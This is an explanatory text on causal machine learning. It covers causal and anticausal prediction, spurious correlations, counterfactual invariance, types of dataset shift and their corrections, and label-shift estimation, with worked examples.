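They also built an artificial translation task in which they could control the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences with ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original, so the task is symmetric until they add noise to one side, which makes that side the effect. Unlabeled data raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100) by 1.8 and 4.1 points in the two causal tasks, and by 38.0 points in both anticausal ones. The much larger anticausal gain fits the prediction, but part of it may arise because the semi-supervised method also trained the model to restore corrupted text, which is close to what the anticausal tasks require.

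Jin and colleagues also tested adapting models to a new domain with a small amount of labeled data. This improved performance by 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones. They interpret this as evidence that P(Y|X) is stable in causal prediction, but it could suggest the opposite. If P(Y|X) hardly changes, the original model should already do well in the new domain, so adaptation should add little.

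Their most direct test of independent mechanisms used compression as a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. In five of six translation datasets, compressing the original text first and then the translation given the original took less space than the reverse order. For English texts translated into Spanish, the total was 2,080 kilobits with the original first and 2,427 with the translation first. The exception was French texts translated into English.

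### Causes and effects together

A doctor who considers both risk factors and symptoms is predicting a disease from its causes, X_C, and its effects, X_E, at once. von Kügelgen and colleagues write the prediction as

P(Y | X_C, X_E) = P(Y | X_C) P(X_E | Y, X_C) / P(X_E | X_C)

The distribution of risk factors, P(X_C), does not appear in the formula, so unlabeled records that list only risk factors don't help. Unlabeled records that list both risk factors and effects can help, but only by improving the estimate of P(X_E | X_C), which combines the two mechanisms in the numerator.

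This calls for a different assumption, the *conditional cluster assumption*, which holds that points in the same cluster, given their causes, have the same label. Suppose the level of a substance in the blood rises steadily with age, and a disease adds a fixed amount. A method that looks for clusters in age and blood level together may separate the young from the old. But people of the same age form two clusters, one sick and one healthy. On an artificial dataset of this type, von Kügelgen and colleagues show that standard semi-supervised methods can get about half the labels wrong, no better than guessing.

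Unlabeled causes also become useful when they are observed together with effects. If a symptom is a noisy copy of the disease, learning to predict the symptom from risk factors is nearly the same as learning to predict the disease. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2019) applied this idea to populations with different risk factors. A region with more smokers has a different P(X_C), but if the disease develops and causes symptoms in the same way there, data from its unlabeled patients can still improve the model. This reduced errors in simulations, under the assumption that risk factors affect symptoms only through the disease. Smoking would violate this assumption because it can cause a cough directly.

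In a more systematic test, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) simulated seven causal structures, with 40 labeled and 10,000 unlabeled examples per dataset. Their paper, *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, compares existing methods with two of their own. One method models each mechanism separately. The other models the mechanisms for the target and its effects jointly when the features include both causes and effects of the target. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over training on the labeled examples alone.

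| Features | All labels revealed | Best existing method | Better of the two new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effects only | 9.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Causes and effects, in a chain | 22.2 | 6.6 | 16.2 |

With causes only, unlabeled data helped very little, although there was room for improvement. With effects only, most existing methods gained less than 1 point and one lost nearly 20, so the right causal direction is far from sufficient for a gain. The large gain for the chain supports the argument about combining causes and effects, although Moore and colleagues knew the true graph in these simulations. On real data about breast tumors and cell proteins, their better method gained only about 2 points, less than the standard deviation across random splits of the data.

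### Whose label is it?

All these predictions require someone to specify the causal direction. The writer's intention causes the image of a handwritten digit, but datasets rarely record intentions. If an annotator looks at the image and types "7", the image causes the label. Jin and colleagues make this distinction for texts labeled with their author's intent. Predicting the intent is anticausal if authors state it before writing, but causal if other people annotate it after reading the text.

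The two labels for a digit, the writer's intention and the annotator's reading, nearly always agree, but a distribution shift can affect them differently. Suppose a mark could be a 1 or a 7, and people start writing more 7s. The probability that the writer meant a 7 goes up, but an annotator who judges each shape by itself will call the mark a 7 as often as before. P(Y|X) therefore changes if Y is the writer's intention and stays the same if Y is the annotator's reading. A post office that sorts letters by postal code needs to know what the writer meant, even if it trained its system on annotators' readings.

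The distinction may not matter much for semi-supervised learning. Images of digits form clusters because writers intend one of ten symbols, and annotators learned to read from the same kind of handwriting. An annotator's rule for assigning labels therefore carries information about P(X), even though the label is an effect of the image. Unlabeled images can help because the mechanisms are not independent in the sense that the prediction requires. But a defender of the theory could offer a similar explanation for nearly any causal task in which unlabeled data turned out to help.

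The same task can also be causal or anticausal, depending on the dataset. Annotators for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, wrote questions about existing text, so predicting the answer is anticausal. For Natural Questions, people found answers to existing search queries, so predicting the answer is causal. In other cases, the choice of direction seems almost arbitrary. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) treats the topic of a news article as an effect of its text, but the genre of a film as a cause of its plot description. One could argue that the topic of an article is also a cause, since an editor may choose it before the article is written. In the paper's experiments, a training method that penalizes unstable associations beat ordinary training on both tasks. This doesn't settle which direction is right, because the experiments kept class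 proportions equal across environments, which removes the change that should cause the most trouble for anticausal prediction.

Star ratings are even harder to classify as causal or anticausal. Jin and colleagues count the classification of reviews as anticausal, since an opinion leads someone to write the review. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) describes three possibilities. A customer may choose a rating and then justify it in writing, or may describe the experience, weigh the pros and cons, and then choose a rating. In the third case, an annotator infers the rating from the text. A fourth possibility is that a bad meal causes both the one-star rating and the angry text. The meal is then a confounder, and neither P(Y|X) nor P(X|Y) has to stay the same when the quality of the restaurants changes.

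The standard collections of Yelp and Amazon reviews don't record which process produced each review. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) proposes inferring it from the text using the peak-end rule from psychology, which holds that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Nobody can check these inferences, because the reviewers were never asked which process they followed. Jin and colleagues recommend recording the causal direction when collecting new data. A review site could log whether users click on the stars before or after they type, but some users will have decided on the rating before they opened the page.

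## What makes a correlation spurious

A program that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews may learn that both "delicious" and "pizza" go with high ratings. Most researchers would call only the pizza correlation spurious, but they would give different reasons. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if chance or a common cause produced it. Machine learning researchers who take a causal view often count any correlation as spurious unless the feature causes the target. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious if they don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) use the word for a model's dependence on something in the input that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. They test for this dependence by changing only that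 part of the input and seeing whether the prediction changes.

Papers often run these definitions together. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from the statistical definition, then formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, although an attribute that correlates with the label in the training data does predict it there. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 papers used the term. 44% appealed to whether a correlation generalizes, 36% to whether it is relevant to the task, and only 4% to causation. (A paper could count more than once.)

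### Where the definitions disagree

If only causes of the target are acceptable features, most medical diagnosis relies on spurious correlations, because symptoms such as a cough are effects of disease. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that excluding such features throws away important information. Under the statistical definition, the correlation between a disease and its symptoms is not spurious, because the disease causes the symptoms, but some very reliable correlations still are. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. The phase of the moon affects both, but neither causes the other. People can still predict the tidal range from the brightness of the moon, and will be able to do so for the foreseeable future.

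Causes can also be unreliable. Altitude affects temperature everywhere, but a rule learned in the Alps fails in Quito if it leaves out latitude.

Instability also doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. At the two invented hospitals, the probability of disease given a charted cough was 47% and 25%. That correlation is spurious by the definition of Arjovsky and colleagues, but a cough is still relevant to diagnosis. The definition also needs a list of environments, because Bell and Wang note that every correlation fails under some possible distribution.

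Relevance is not a simple criterion either. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes punctuation, which has nothing to do with whether a review is positive, from words like "not", whose effect depends on the context. Researchers have called both spurious, but a model needs to take "not" into account to understand a review. A word can also matter without correlating with the label. In an example adapted from *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), half of the positive reviews say that the food "was great" and half that it "wasn't disappointing", while the negative reviews are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". Neither "wasn't" nor "great" is more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, yet changing either word reverses the meaning.

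### The cow and the grass

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. It learns to classify green landscapes as cows, then misclassifies cows at the beach. The grass is clearly the spurious feature, but calling it "non-causal" doesn't distinguish it from the animal's outline, because editing either one in a photograph doesn't change which animal stood in front of the camera. Arjovsky and colleagues locate causation among the things the camera captured, not among pixels. On that view the cow causes its outline, so the outline is like a symptom. The statistical definition accepts symptoms, but it doesn't reliably exclude the grass, because the grass in the picture is also an effect of the animal if the cow walked to the pasture to eat.

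The causal definition could still work if the target were the annotator's label. Annotators look at the outline, so it causes the label, and the grass mostly doesn't. But it would be odd if the grass stopped being spurious when the labels came from the farmer who owned the cows instead.

Instability identifies grass as the spurious feature if the environments differ in how often cows appear on it. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape presumably doesn't. If the figure were 80% in both countries, comparing them would not reveal the problem, and the network would still fail on pictures of cows at the beach.

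Altering the background shows that the correlation between grass and cows is spurious without data from a second country, because a cow on a beach is still a cow. However, someone first has to decide that the label should depend on the animal. A program that classifies terrain from the same photographs should rely on the grass, and using the cow would be a shortcut. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data alone, and Eisenstein argues that it can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain.

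### Confounding and selection

Veitch and colleagues write Z for the attribute that shouldn't matter. Confounding is one reason Z and the label Y can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose books get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers are more likely to mark reviews as helpful. Positive reviews will then get more "helpful" votes even if their tone has no effect on voters. The correlation will weaken on a site that sells few books.

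Selection can create a spurious correlation between two variables even if they have no common cause. Suppose that half of all horror films and half of all romantic comedies are good, but a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, good or bad, whereas horror films rarely do unless they are good. In the dataset, horror films are therefore more likely than romantic comedies to be good. The scenario comes from Veitch and colleagues, and the numbers are invented.

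| Films | Good | Bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All horror | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| All romantic comedies | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Horror with 100+ reviews | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Romantic comedies with 100+ reviews | 40 | 40 | 50% |

In the dataset, horror films are much more likely to be good than other films, although genre and quality are unrelated among films in general. The correlation arises because the dataset includes only films with many reviews, and the number of reviews is a collider, meaning that both genre and quality affect it. Adding more films selected by the same rule would not remove the correlation, but adding the films with few reviews would. A program trained on the dataset and then used on all films would overrate horror.

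A shortcut can also be an effect of the label itself. Grunenwald and colleagues created all three kinds of shortcut in a task that involved predicting whether book reviews were helpful. On familiar data, ordinary training scored 87% with confounding, 84% with selection and 81% with a shortcut that the label generated. When they reversed the shortcut, the scores fell to 50%, 54% and 12%. (The shortcuts differed in strength, so these figures don't show which kind is worst in general.)

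### Counterfactual invariance

To make their test precise, Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the input that would have existed if Z had been z and all else had been the same. They call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to Z when changing Z in this way never changes the prediction:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))  for all values z and z′

If f predicts a film's rating from a review, X(z′) might be the same review with Hugh Grant in place of Adam Sandler. Grunenwald and colleagues ran a similar test on a classifier. They inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive reviews in its training data and Sandler's mostly into negative ones. The classifier was right on 76% of unaltered test reviews, 87% of reviews with the name usually paired with their sentiment in training, and 57% of reviews with the other name.

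The meaning of "all else the same" depends on how Z is defined. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the second sentence is much more likely to contradict the first if it contains a word like "not". Inserting "not" into a finished sentence often changes the correct answer, so a model should not be invariant to this edit. Veitch and colleagues instead define Z as the writer's intention to use negation, and Y as the label the writer had to illustrate. X(z) is then what the same person would have written for the same label, with or without negation, and an ideal reader would give both versions the same answer.

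Nobody can observe both versions of such a sentence. But a counterfactually invariant predictor uses only the part of X that Z does not affect, and d-separation shows how that part relates to Z in ordinary data:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y  if Y causes X
f(X) ⊥ Z  if X causes Y, and a confounder links Y and Z
f(X) ⊥ Z | Y  if X causes Y, and selection links Y and Z

The last line also requires the association to be *purely spurious*, meaning that, given Z and the part of X that Z does not affect, the rest of X provides no further information about Y.

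In the film example, quality causes the praise in a review, and genre correlates with praise only through quality. Among films of equal quality, praise therefore does not depend on genre. In other cases, such as "helpful" votes, the text causes the target Y. If a confounder also links Y and Z, then Y is a collider between the text and the confounder. Conditioning on Y would create a dependence between them, so the independence holds only without conditioning on Y.

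Enforcing the wrong condition can do harm. Suppose a classifier looks only at praise and predicts "good" for 90% of good films and 10% of bad ones, whatever the genre. It is counterfactually invariant. In the selected dataset it nevertheless predicts "good" for 74% of horror films and 50% of romantic comedies. The gap is

(0.8 − 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24

Penalizing this gap during training pushes the classifier to predict "good" less readily for horror films, which requires it to detect horror. If it still treats the genres alike, it can close the gap only by making the second factor zero, that is, by predicting "good" equally often for good and bad films.

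Veitch and colleagues found both kinds of harm when they trained language models with each penalty. In one anticausal task, they attached suffixes to common words such as "the" so that the suffix correlated with the rating. Swapping the suffixes changed 1.4% of predictions under the correct penalty and at least 2.8% under the wrong one. The wrong penalty also badly reduced accuracy when it was strong. In another anticausal task, the model predicted whether a review was about clothing, and they tested it by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The model was more sensitive to this swap with the wrong penalty than with no penalty.

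If Z is a protected attribute such as race, counterfactual invariance becomes counterfactual fairness, and the independences become standard measures of fairness between groups. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, added cases. For example, if selection depends on the features, as when a bank has data only on its own customers, the matching condition is Y ⊥ Z | f(X). They tested three structures using census data on income and a simulated protected attribute. Each time, their counterfactually fair predictor met the matching condition to within 0.004 but missed the other two by 0.08 to 0.82, so an auditor using either of those measures would have called it unfair.

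### Independence without invariance

A predictor can meet the correct condition without being invariant, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. Invariance must hold for each input, but the condition only compares groups of inputs. Suppose half of all pizza reviews and half of all sushi reviews are long. A program rates pizza reviews as positive if they are long and sushi reviews as positive if they are short. Half the reviews of each dish are rated positive, so the rating is independent of the dish, f(X) ⊥ Z, but replacing pizza with sushi in any review flips its rating.

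Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that independence alone doesn't limit how many predictions would change. Base rates can limit this number. If the program rated 90% of the reviews of each dish as positive, their formula implies that swapping the dish could flip at most 20% of ratings. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a weaker, distributional definition, which requires only that the distribution of outcomes stay the same when Z changes. The program that flips every rating would satisfy this definition.

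Anthis and Veitch assume *faithfulness*, which means that no effects cancel out exactly. Under this assumption, the matching independence and counterfactual fairness are equivalent. The pizza program violates it, because the effect of the dish on long reviews cancels its effect on short ones. Such a coincidence is unlikely in nature, but more likely in a model trained to satisfy the independence, since balancing the two effects lowers the penalty as much as ignoring the dish does. The low rate of changed predictions in the suffix experiment suggests that this did not happen much there, but Veitch and colleagues could check only because they knew how to construct the altered reviews.

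Exact invariance may also be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans show that, for categorical variables, a predictor in almost any causal model can be exactly invariant only if it ignores every feature that Z affects. If race affects every feature in a dataset, the only counterfactually fair predictor gives everyone the same score. This result doesn't rule out nearly invariant predictors. But ignoring whatever Z affects can make predictions less accurate, even when other features remain. For example, Veitch and colleagues suggest that enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which other customers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that additional detail.

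## Kinds of dataset shift as changes in a causal graph

Whether a correlation still holds at a new hospital depends on what is different there. Researchers have names for the common kinds of difference, such as covariate shift and label shift, but they use them inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder et al., 2012) collects several definitions of covariate shift that require P(Y|X) to stay the same, and one that requires it to change.

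Causal graphs make the differences between these names clearer. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey (2009) tied each kind of shift to a causal model. Moreno-Torres and colleagues defined their kinds of shift separately for features that cause the target and features caused by it. *Report of the First International Workshop on Learning over Multiple Contexts* (Ferri, Flach and Lachiche, 2015) describes a graph notation by Kull and Flach (2014) that covers the known patterns of shift and adds new ones. Castro, Walker and Glocker drew the graphs for medical images in *Causality matters in medical imaging*.

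### One arrow from the hospital

Let H be the hospital, as before, and suppose that it acts on only one mechanism. With one feature X and one target Y, there are four possible graphs:

H → X → Y  (covariate shift)
X → Y ← H  (concept shift)
H → Y → X  (label shift)
Y → X ← H  (manifestation shift)

In the first graph, X blocks the path from H to Y, so P(Y|X) is the same at every hospital. Storkey's example is a model that uses people's smoking habits to predict whether they will have lung cancer in five years. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but (passive smoking aside) it doesn't change the risk for someone who smokes as much as before. The old predictor still works, even though cancer becomes rarer.

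Concept shift changes the process that produces the target. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of sepsis, whose official definition moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. The same patient could have sepsis under one definition and not under the other. No calculation on the old labels yields the new rule, so someone has to relabel at least some of the cases. (Many papers call any change in P(Y|X) a concept shift, which would usually include the last two graphs as well.)

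In label shift, Y blocks the path from H to X, so P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose an outbreak raises the disease rate at the first invented hospital from 10% to 20%, while nurses record coughs as before. The probability of disease given a charted cough rises from 47% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. As with the parcels, Bayes' rule with the new P(Y) corrects the predictor, and there are ways to estimate the new rate from unlabeled data. The choice of measure also matters because, as *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns, accuracy and the F1 score, two of the most common measures for medical image classifiers, depend on how common the disease is.

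Label shift and covariate shift can coincide. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that if the features determine the label completely, P(Y|X) can't change, even when Y causes X.

In manifestation shift, the disease is as common as before but looks different. Butler and colleagues imagine a country that widens its screening for lung cancer. Doctors then find some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight, so weight loss becomes a weaker sign of the disease. A symptom affected by such a shift can still help detect the disease, although Butler and colleagues write that it can't. At the second invented hospital, a charted cough still raises the probability of disease from 10% to 25%, though the old model wrongly puts it at 47%.

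Correcting that figure without new labels requires strong assumptions about the form of the change. In 2013, Kun Zhang and colleagues studied label shift and manifestation shift, which they called *target shift* and *conditional shift*. They assumed that the features of each class only move or stretch.

P(X|Y) can also change because the hospital measures patients differently, as with the nurses' checklist. To separate the two cases, Castro and colleagues place the patient's actual anatomy Z between the disease and the image:

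Y → Z → X

An arrow from H to Z is *manifestation shift*, and an arrow from H to X is *acquisition shift*, such as that caused by a new scanner. Acquisition shift is often easier to repair, because one can correct the images themselves. Storkey's example is gamma correction, which adjusts the brightness curve of one photograph until its pixels have the same distribution as those of another. This assumes that both cameras photographed similar scenes. If one hospital has more pneumonia, its chest X-rays should contain more white patches, and forcing the distributions to match would hide some of the disease. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns of a similar failure, in which a method that handles acquisition shift well fails when the disease rate changes.

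### Weighting the training data

Under covariate shift, training examples can stand in for patients at the new hospital if each counts in proportion to how common such patients are there. Let P be the training distribution and P* the new one. Since P(y|x) is the same in both, the risk at the new hospital is

risk*(f) = Σ P*(x) P(y|x) ℓ(y, f(x))
= Σ [P*(x)/P(x)] P(x) P(y|x) ℓ(y, f(x))
= E[ w(X) ℓ(Y, f(X)) ]  with w(x) = P*(x)/P(x)

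The sums run over all values of x and y, and the expectation is over the training distribution. *Importance weighting* therefore minimizes the average of w(xᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) over the training examples. Estimating the weights requires only unlabeled data from the new hospital.

For example, suppose that 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones will develop a disease. The training hospital has 80% younger patients and the new one has 20%. A model so simple that it must give everyone the same risk learns 10% from the training data, but the best single figure for the new hospital is 25%. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for younger patients and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for older ones, and the weighted average is

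0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 25%

A model that can give each age group its own risk learns 5% and 30% with or without the weights. The same holds for any model flexible enough to represent P(Y|X), because it can fit its prediction at each x separately, and multiplying all the losses at one x by the same number doesn't change which prediction is best. Storkey therefore argues that the benefit of weighting is computational. It lets us fit a straight line to the part of a curve where the new patients are, instead of modeling the whole curve.

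Weighting also makes estimates noisier. In the example, 1,000 training patients include 200 older ones, who supply 80% of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 308, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 308 patients. For a flexible model, weighting adds this noise with little or no benefit. Weights are still useful for estimating how well such a model will perform at the new hospital, because its average loss depends on the mix of patients.

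If the training data include no patients over 80, P(x) is zero for them, so the weight is undefined and there are no examples to apply it to. Nothing in the data determines a flexible model's predictions for these patients either. A simpler model might extrapolate correctly, but only if its assumed form holds beyond the training data. Near-zero coverage is almost as bad. If a group makes up 0.1% of the training data and 20% of the new patients, each of its few training examples gets a weight of 200.

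When the features include both causes and effects of Y, weighting by the causes alone can be enough. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe regions that differ only in their risk factors (H → X_C → Y → X_E). In this case, weighting each patient by P*(x_C)/P(x_C) corrects the whole joint distribution, including the symptoms.

None of this works if the shift is of another kind. In a hypothetical case from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a hospital where the inputs have a different distribution. Importance weighting barely helps because the hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The right solution would have been to recalibrate the measurements.

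### Selected samples and hidden causes

With selection, the arrows point the other way, into a variable S that is 1 for people in the training data and 0 for everyone else. The features or the target can affect S, but S affects neither.

If S depends only on X, the sample has the same P(Y|X) as the population. This is true even if Y causes X, because X blocks the path Y → X → S. Discarding blurry scans therefore doesn't change the probability of disease given a scan. By Bayes' rule, the weights are

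w(x) = P(S=1)/P(S=1|x)

and a well-calibrated classifier that predicts who was included can supply them. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of lenders, who see repayments only from applicants they approved but keep everyone's application forms. If a lender rejects all applicants below some income, P(S=1|x) is zero for them and the weights don't exist.

If S depends only on Y, the result is label shift. Researchers often cause it on purpose by discarding healthy patients until a rare disease makes up half of the training set. The model's predicted probabilities of disease are then far too high for ordinary patients unless someone corrects them.

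Selection is harder to handle when it depends on both X and Y. Castro and colleagues describe a dataset of skin lesions with biopsy results, which includes only patients whose lesions looked suspicious. If doctors judged by the image alone, this would be selection on X. If they also considered family history, which affects the risk of cancer, the sample's P(Y|X) can differ from the population's. The economist James Heckman developed a correction that models selection and outcome together, using two linear equations whose errors may be correlated. It often works poorly without a variable that predicts selection well but does not help predict the outcome.

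A hidden confounder can cause even more trouble. Take the earlier example of dust at work (U), which causes both a lung disease and a cough, and suppose for simplicity that neither of these affects the other. In both of two towns, 40% of dust-exposed workers and 10% of other people have the disease, while 70% and 20%, respectively, have a cough. The towns differ only in how many people work in dust, which is 20% in the first and 60% in the second. Moving from the first town to the second, we get:

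P(disease): 16% → 28%
P(cough): 30% → 50%
P(disease | cough): 24% → 35%
P(cough | disease): 45% → 63%

None of the four names fits this shift, although only one mechanism changed. It is not covariate shift, because P(Y|X) changes, and it is not label shift, because P(X|Y) changes. Concept shift and manifestation shift, as drawn above, require P(X) and P(Y), respectively, to stay the same, and both change here. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that P(X,Y|U) remains stable, but this helps only if U has been recorded.

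In another simulation, Y rises with X within each environment, but the average level of U differs between environments. A regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope for Y on X. Adding a feature informative about U improved predictions in new environments. In the dust example, a patient's occupation could be such a feature.

| Shift | Graph | Stays fixed | Changes | Medical example | Remedy |
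|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | H → X → Y | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | Fewer people smoke | None for a flexible model with coverage; otherwise weights |
| Concept | X → Y ← H | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | New definition of sepsis | Relabel cases |
| Label | H → Y → X | P(X\|Y) | P(Y), so also P(Y\|X) | Outbreak | Replace P(Y) in Bayes' rule |
| Manifestation | Y → X ← H | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Screening finds cancer earlier | New labels, or assumptions about the form of the change |
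| Selection | X → S ← Y | P(Y\|X) if S depends only on X; P(X\|Y) if only on Y | Possibly everything if S depends on both | Biopsies only of suspicious lesions | Weights, or a model of the selection |
| Hidden confounder | H → U, X ← U → Y | P(X,Y\|U) | Possibly everything else | More people work in dust | Record U or a proxy for it |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both factors of the joint distribution change, because they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time. Butler and colleagues say that such shifts are "more common than not in healthcare". The dust example suggests that both factors can easily change together, and that the problem may be solvable for anyone who can record the right variable.

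### Finding the mechanism that changed

With labeled data from both hospitals and a correct graph, one can test each mechanism separately. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, pool the data, add the hospital as a variable, and check for each variable V whether

V ⊥ H | parents of V

If this independence fails, the mechanism that produces V differs between the hospitals.

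Their method also measures how much each change matters, by replacing the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time. Suppose smoking affects the risk of a disease. At the first hospital, 20% of patients smoke, and the disease affects 30% of smokers and 5% of nonsmokers, or 10% of all patients. At the second, 50% smoke, and the disease affects 50% of smokers and 5% of nonsmokers, or 27.5% of all patients. If we update the smoking rate first, it accounts for 7.5 points of the increase. If we update it second, it accounts for 13.5. Budhathoki and colleagues average each change's contribution over all orders, which gives its *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory. This assigns 10.5 points to the higher smoking rate and 7 to the greater risk among smokers, for a total of 17.5.

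They applied the method to 30,718 records from the 1994 US census to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. The method attributed nearly the whole gap to differences in occupation between men and women with the same education. This result can't be checked against a known answer, and the graph leaves out working hours, which could affect income directly. In simulations with a known answer and the correct graph, fitting the right type of model gave close estimates. With a more flexible type, the errors grew with the size of the shift.

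An analyst using an incorrect causal graph can attribute a shift to changes that never happened. At the two invented hospitals, an analyst who believes that the charted cough causes the disease will find that both P(X) and P(Y|X) changed. In the Shapley calculation, more frequent coughs then raise the disease rate by 6.5 points, and a weaker effect of coughs lowers it by 6.5. Someone who expects changes to be sparse might prefer the correct graph, which needs only one change. But in the dust example, P(X), P(Y|X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) all change, so neither causal direction between cough and disease explains the shift with a single change.

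The method therefore requires a graph that is correct, the same in both environments, and free of hidden confounders. It also requires coverage, since it applies the new mechanism to the old patients and vice versa. Later work mostly keeps this framework. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) uses it to compare, for example, this week's data with data from an earlier period. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) learns the graph from data, so an expert doesn't have to draw it, but mistakes in the learned graph can carry over into the attribution.

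Often there are no labels from the new hospital. The images may still help identify the shift, because a new scanner can alter them in ways that a change in the proportion of sick patients alone would not. The framework in *Automatic dataset shift identification* sorts shifts in medical images into changes in disease rate, changes in the images, and both.

A single yes-or-no feature contains no such clue. Suppose an analyst knows only that 17% of charts mention a cough at the first invented hospital and 36% do at the second. An analyst who assumes covariate shift leaves the probability of disease given a cough at 47%. One who assumes label shift solves 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.36, concludes that 37% of patients at the second hospital have the disease, and raises the probability given a cough to 83%. The true figure is 25%, so the label shift correction makes the predictor much worse. The analyst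 could probably have found the mistake by asking a nurse how the hospital records coughs.

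## Estimating and correcting a change in label frequencies

The label shift correction failed for the charted coughs because the hospitals differed in how they took notes. If a disease has really become rarer or more common but still causes the same symptoms, the correction is exact. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker showed in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* how to apply it without retraining to a classifier that outputs probabilities. One of their examples was the case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

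The derivation uses *odds*, the probability that a patient is sick divided by the probability that the patient is healthy. Let P be the training distribution, P* the new one, and 1 and 0 the labels for sick and healthy. By Bayes' rule,

P(1|x)/P(0|x) = [P(x|1)/P(x|0)] × [P(1)/P(0)]

The same equation holds for P*, and under label shift the factor P(x|1)/P(x|0) is identical in both. Dividing one equation by the other removes it:

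P*(1|x)/P*(0|x) = P(1|x)/P(0|x) × [P*(1)/P*(0)] / [P(1)/P(0)]

To update a patient's odds of disease, we multiply them by the new odds in the population divided by the old odds in the population. With more than two classes, we multiply each class's predicted probability by the weight w(y) = P*(y)/P(y) and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a detector is trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and then used at a hospital where 10% are sick. In training, a score of 0.80 means the odds of sickness are 4. The population odds fall from 1 to 1/9 at the hospital, so the odds for a patient with that score fall to 4/9, a probability of 0.31. Every patient's odds fall by the same factor, so the ranking of patients and the AUC don't change, but the hospital would have to raise the cutoff on the old scores from 0.5 to 0.9 to flag only patients who are more likely sick than healthy.

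### Working back from the detector's errors

Usually nobody knows the new disease rate. Suppose the detector flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and that it flags 27% of patients at the new hospital. That 27% is a poor estimate of the disease rate, since it includes many false alarms. But the detector sees only X, so if P(X|Y) is unchanged, its error rates are unchanged too. The disease rate p must then satisfy

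0.27 = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)
p = (0.27 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 10%

Epidemiologists were using this idea by the 1960s. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, analyzed it for modern classifiers and named it *black box shift estimation*, because it needs only the classifier's predictions. Their version handles any number of classes. Let C be the *confusion matrix*, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of held-out training examples with prediction i and true label j. Let μ list the share of each prediction in the new data. Then

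μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ

For the detector, these equations are

0.27 = 0.45 w₁ + 0.10 w₀
0.73 = 0.05 w₁ + 0.40 w₀

and the solution is w₁ = 0.2 and w₀ = 1.8. Multiplying each weight by the old rate of 50% gives 10% sick and 90% healthy.

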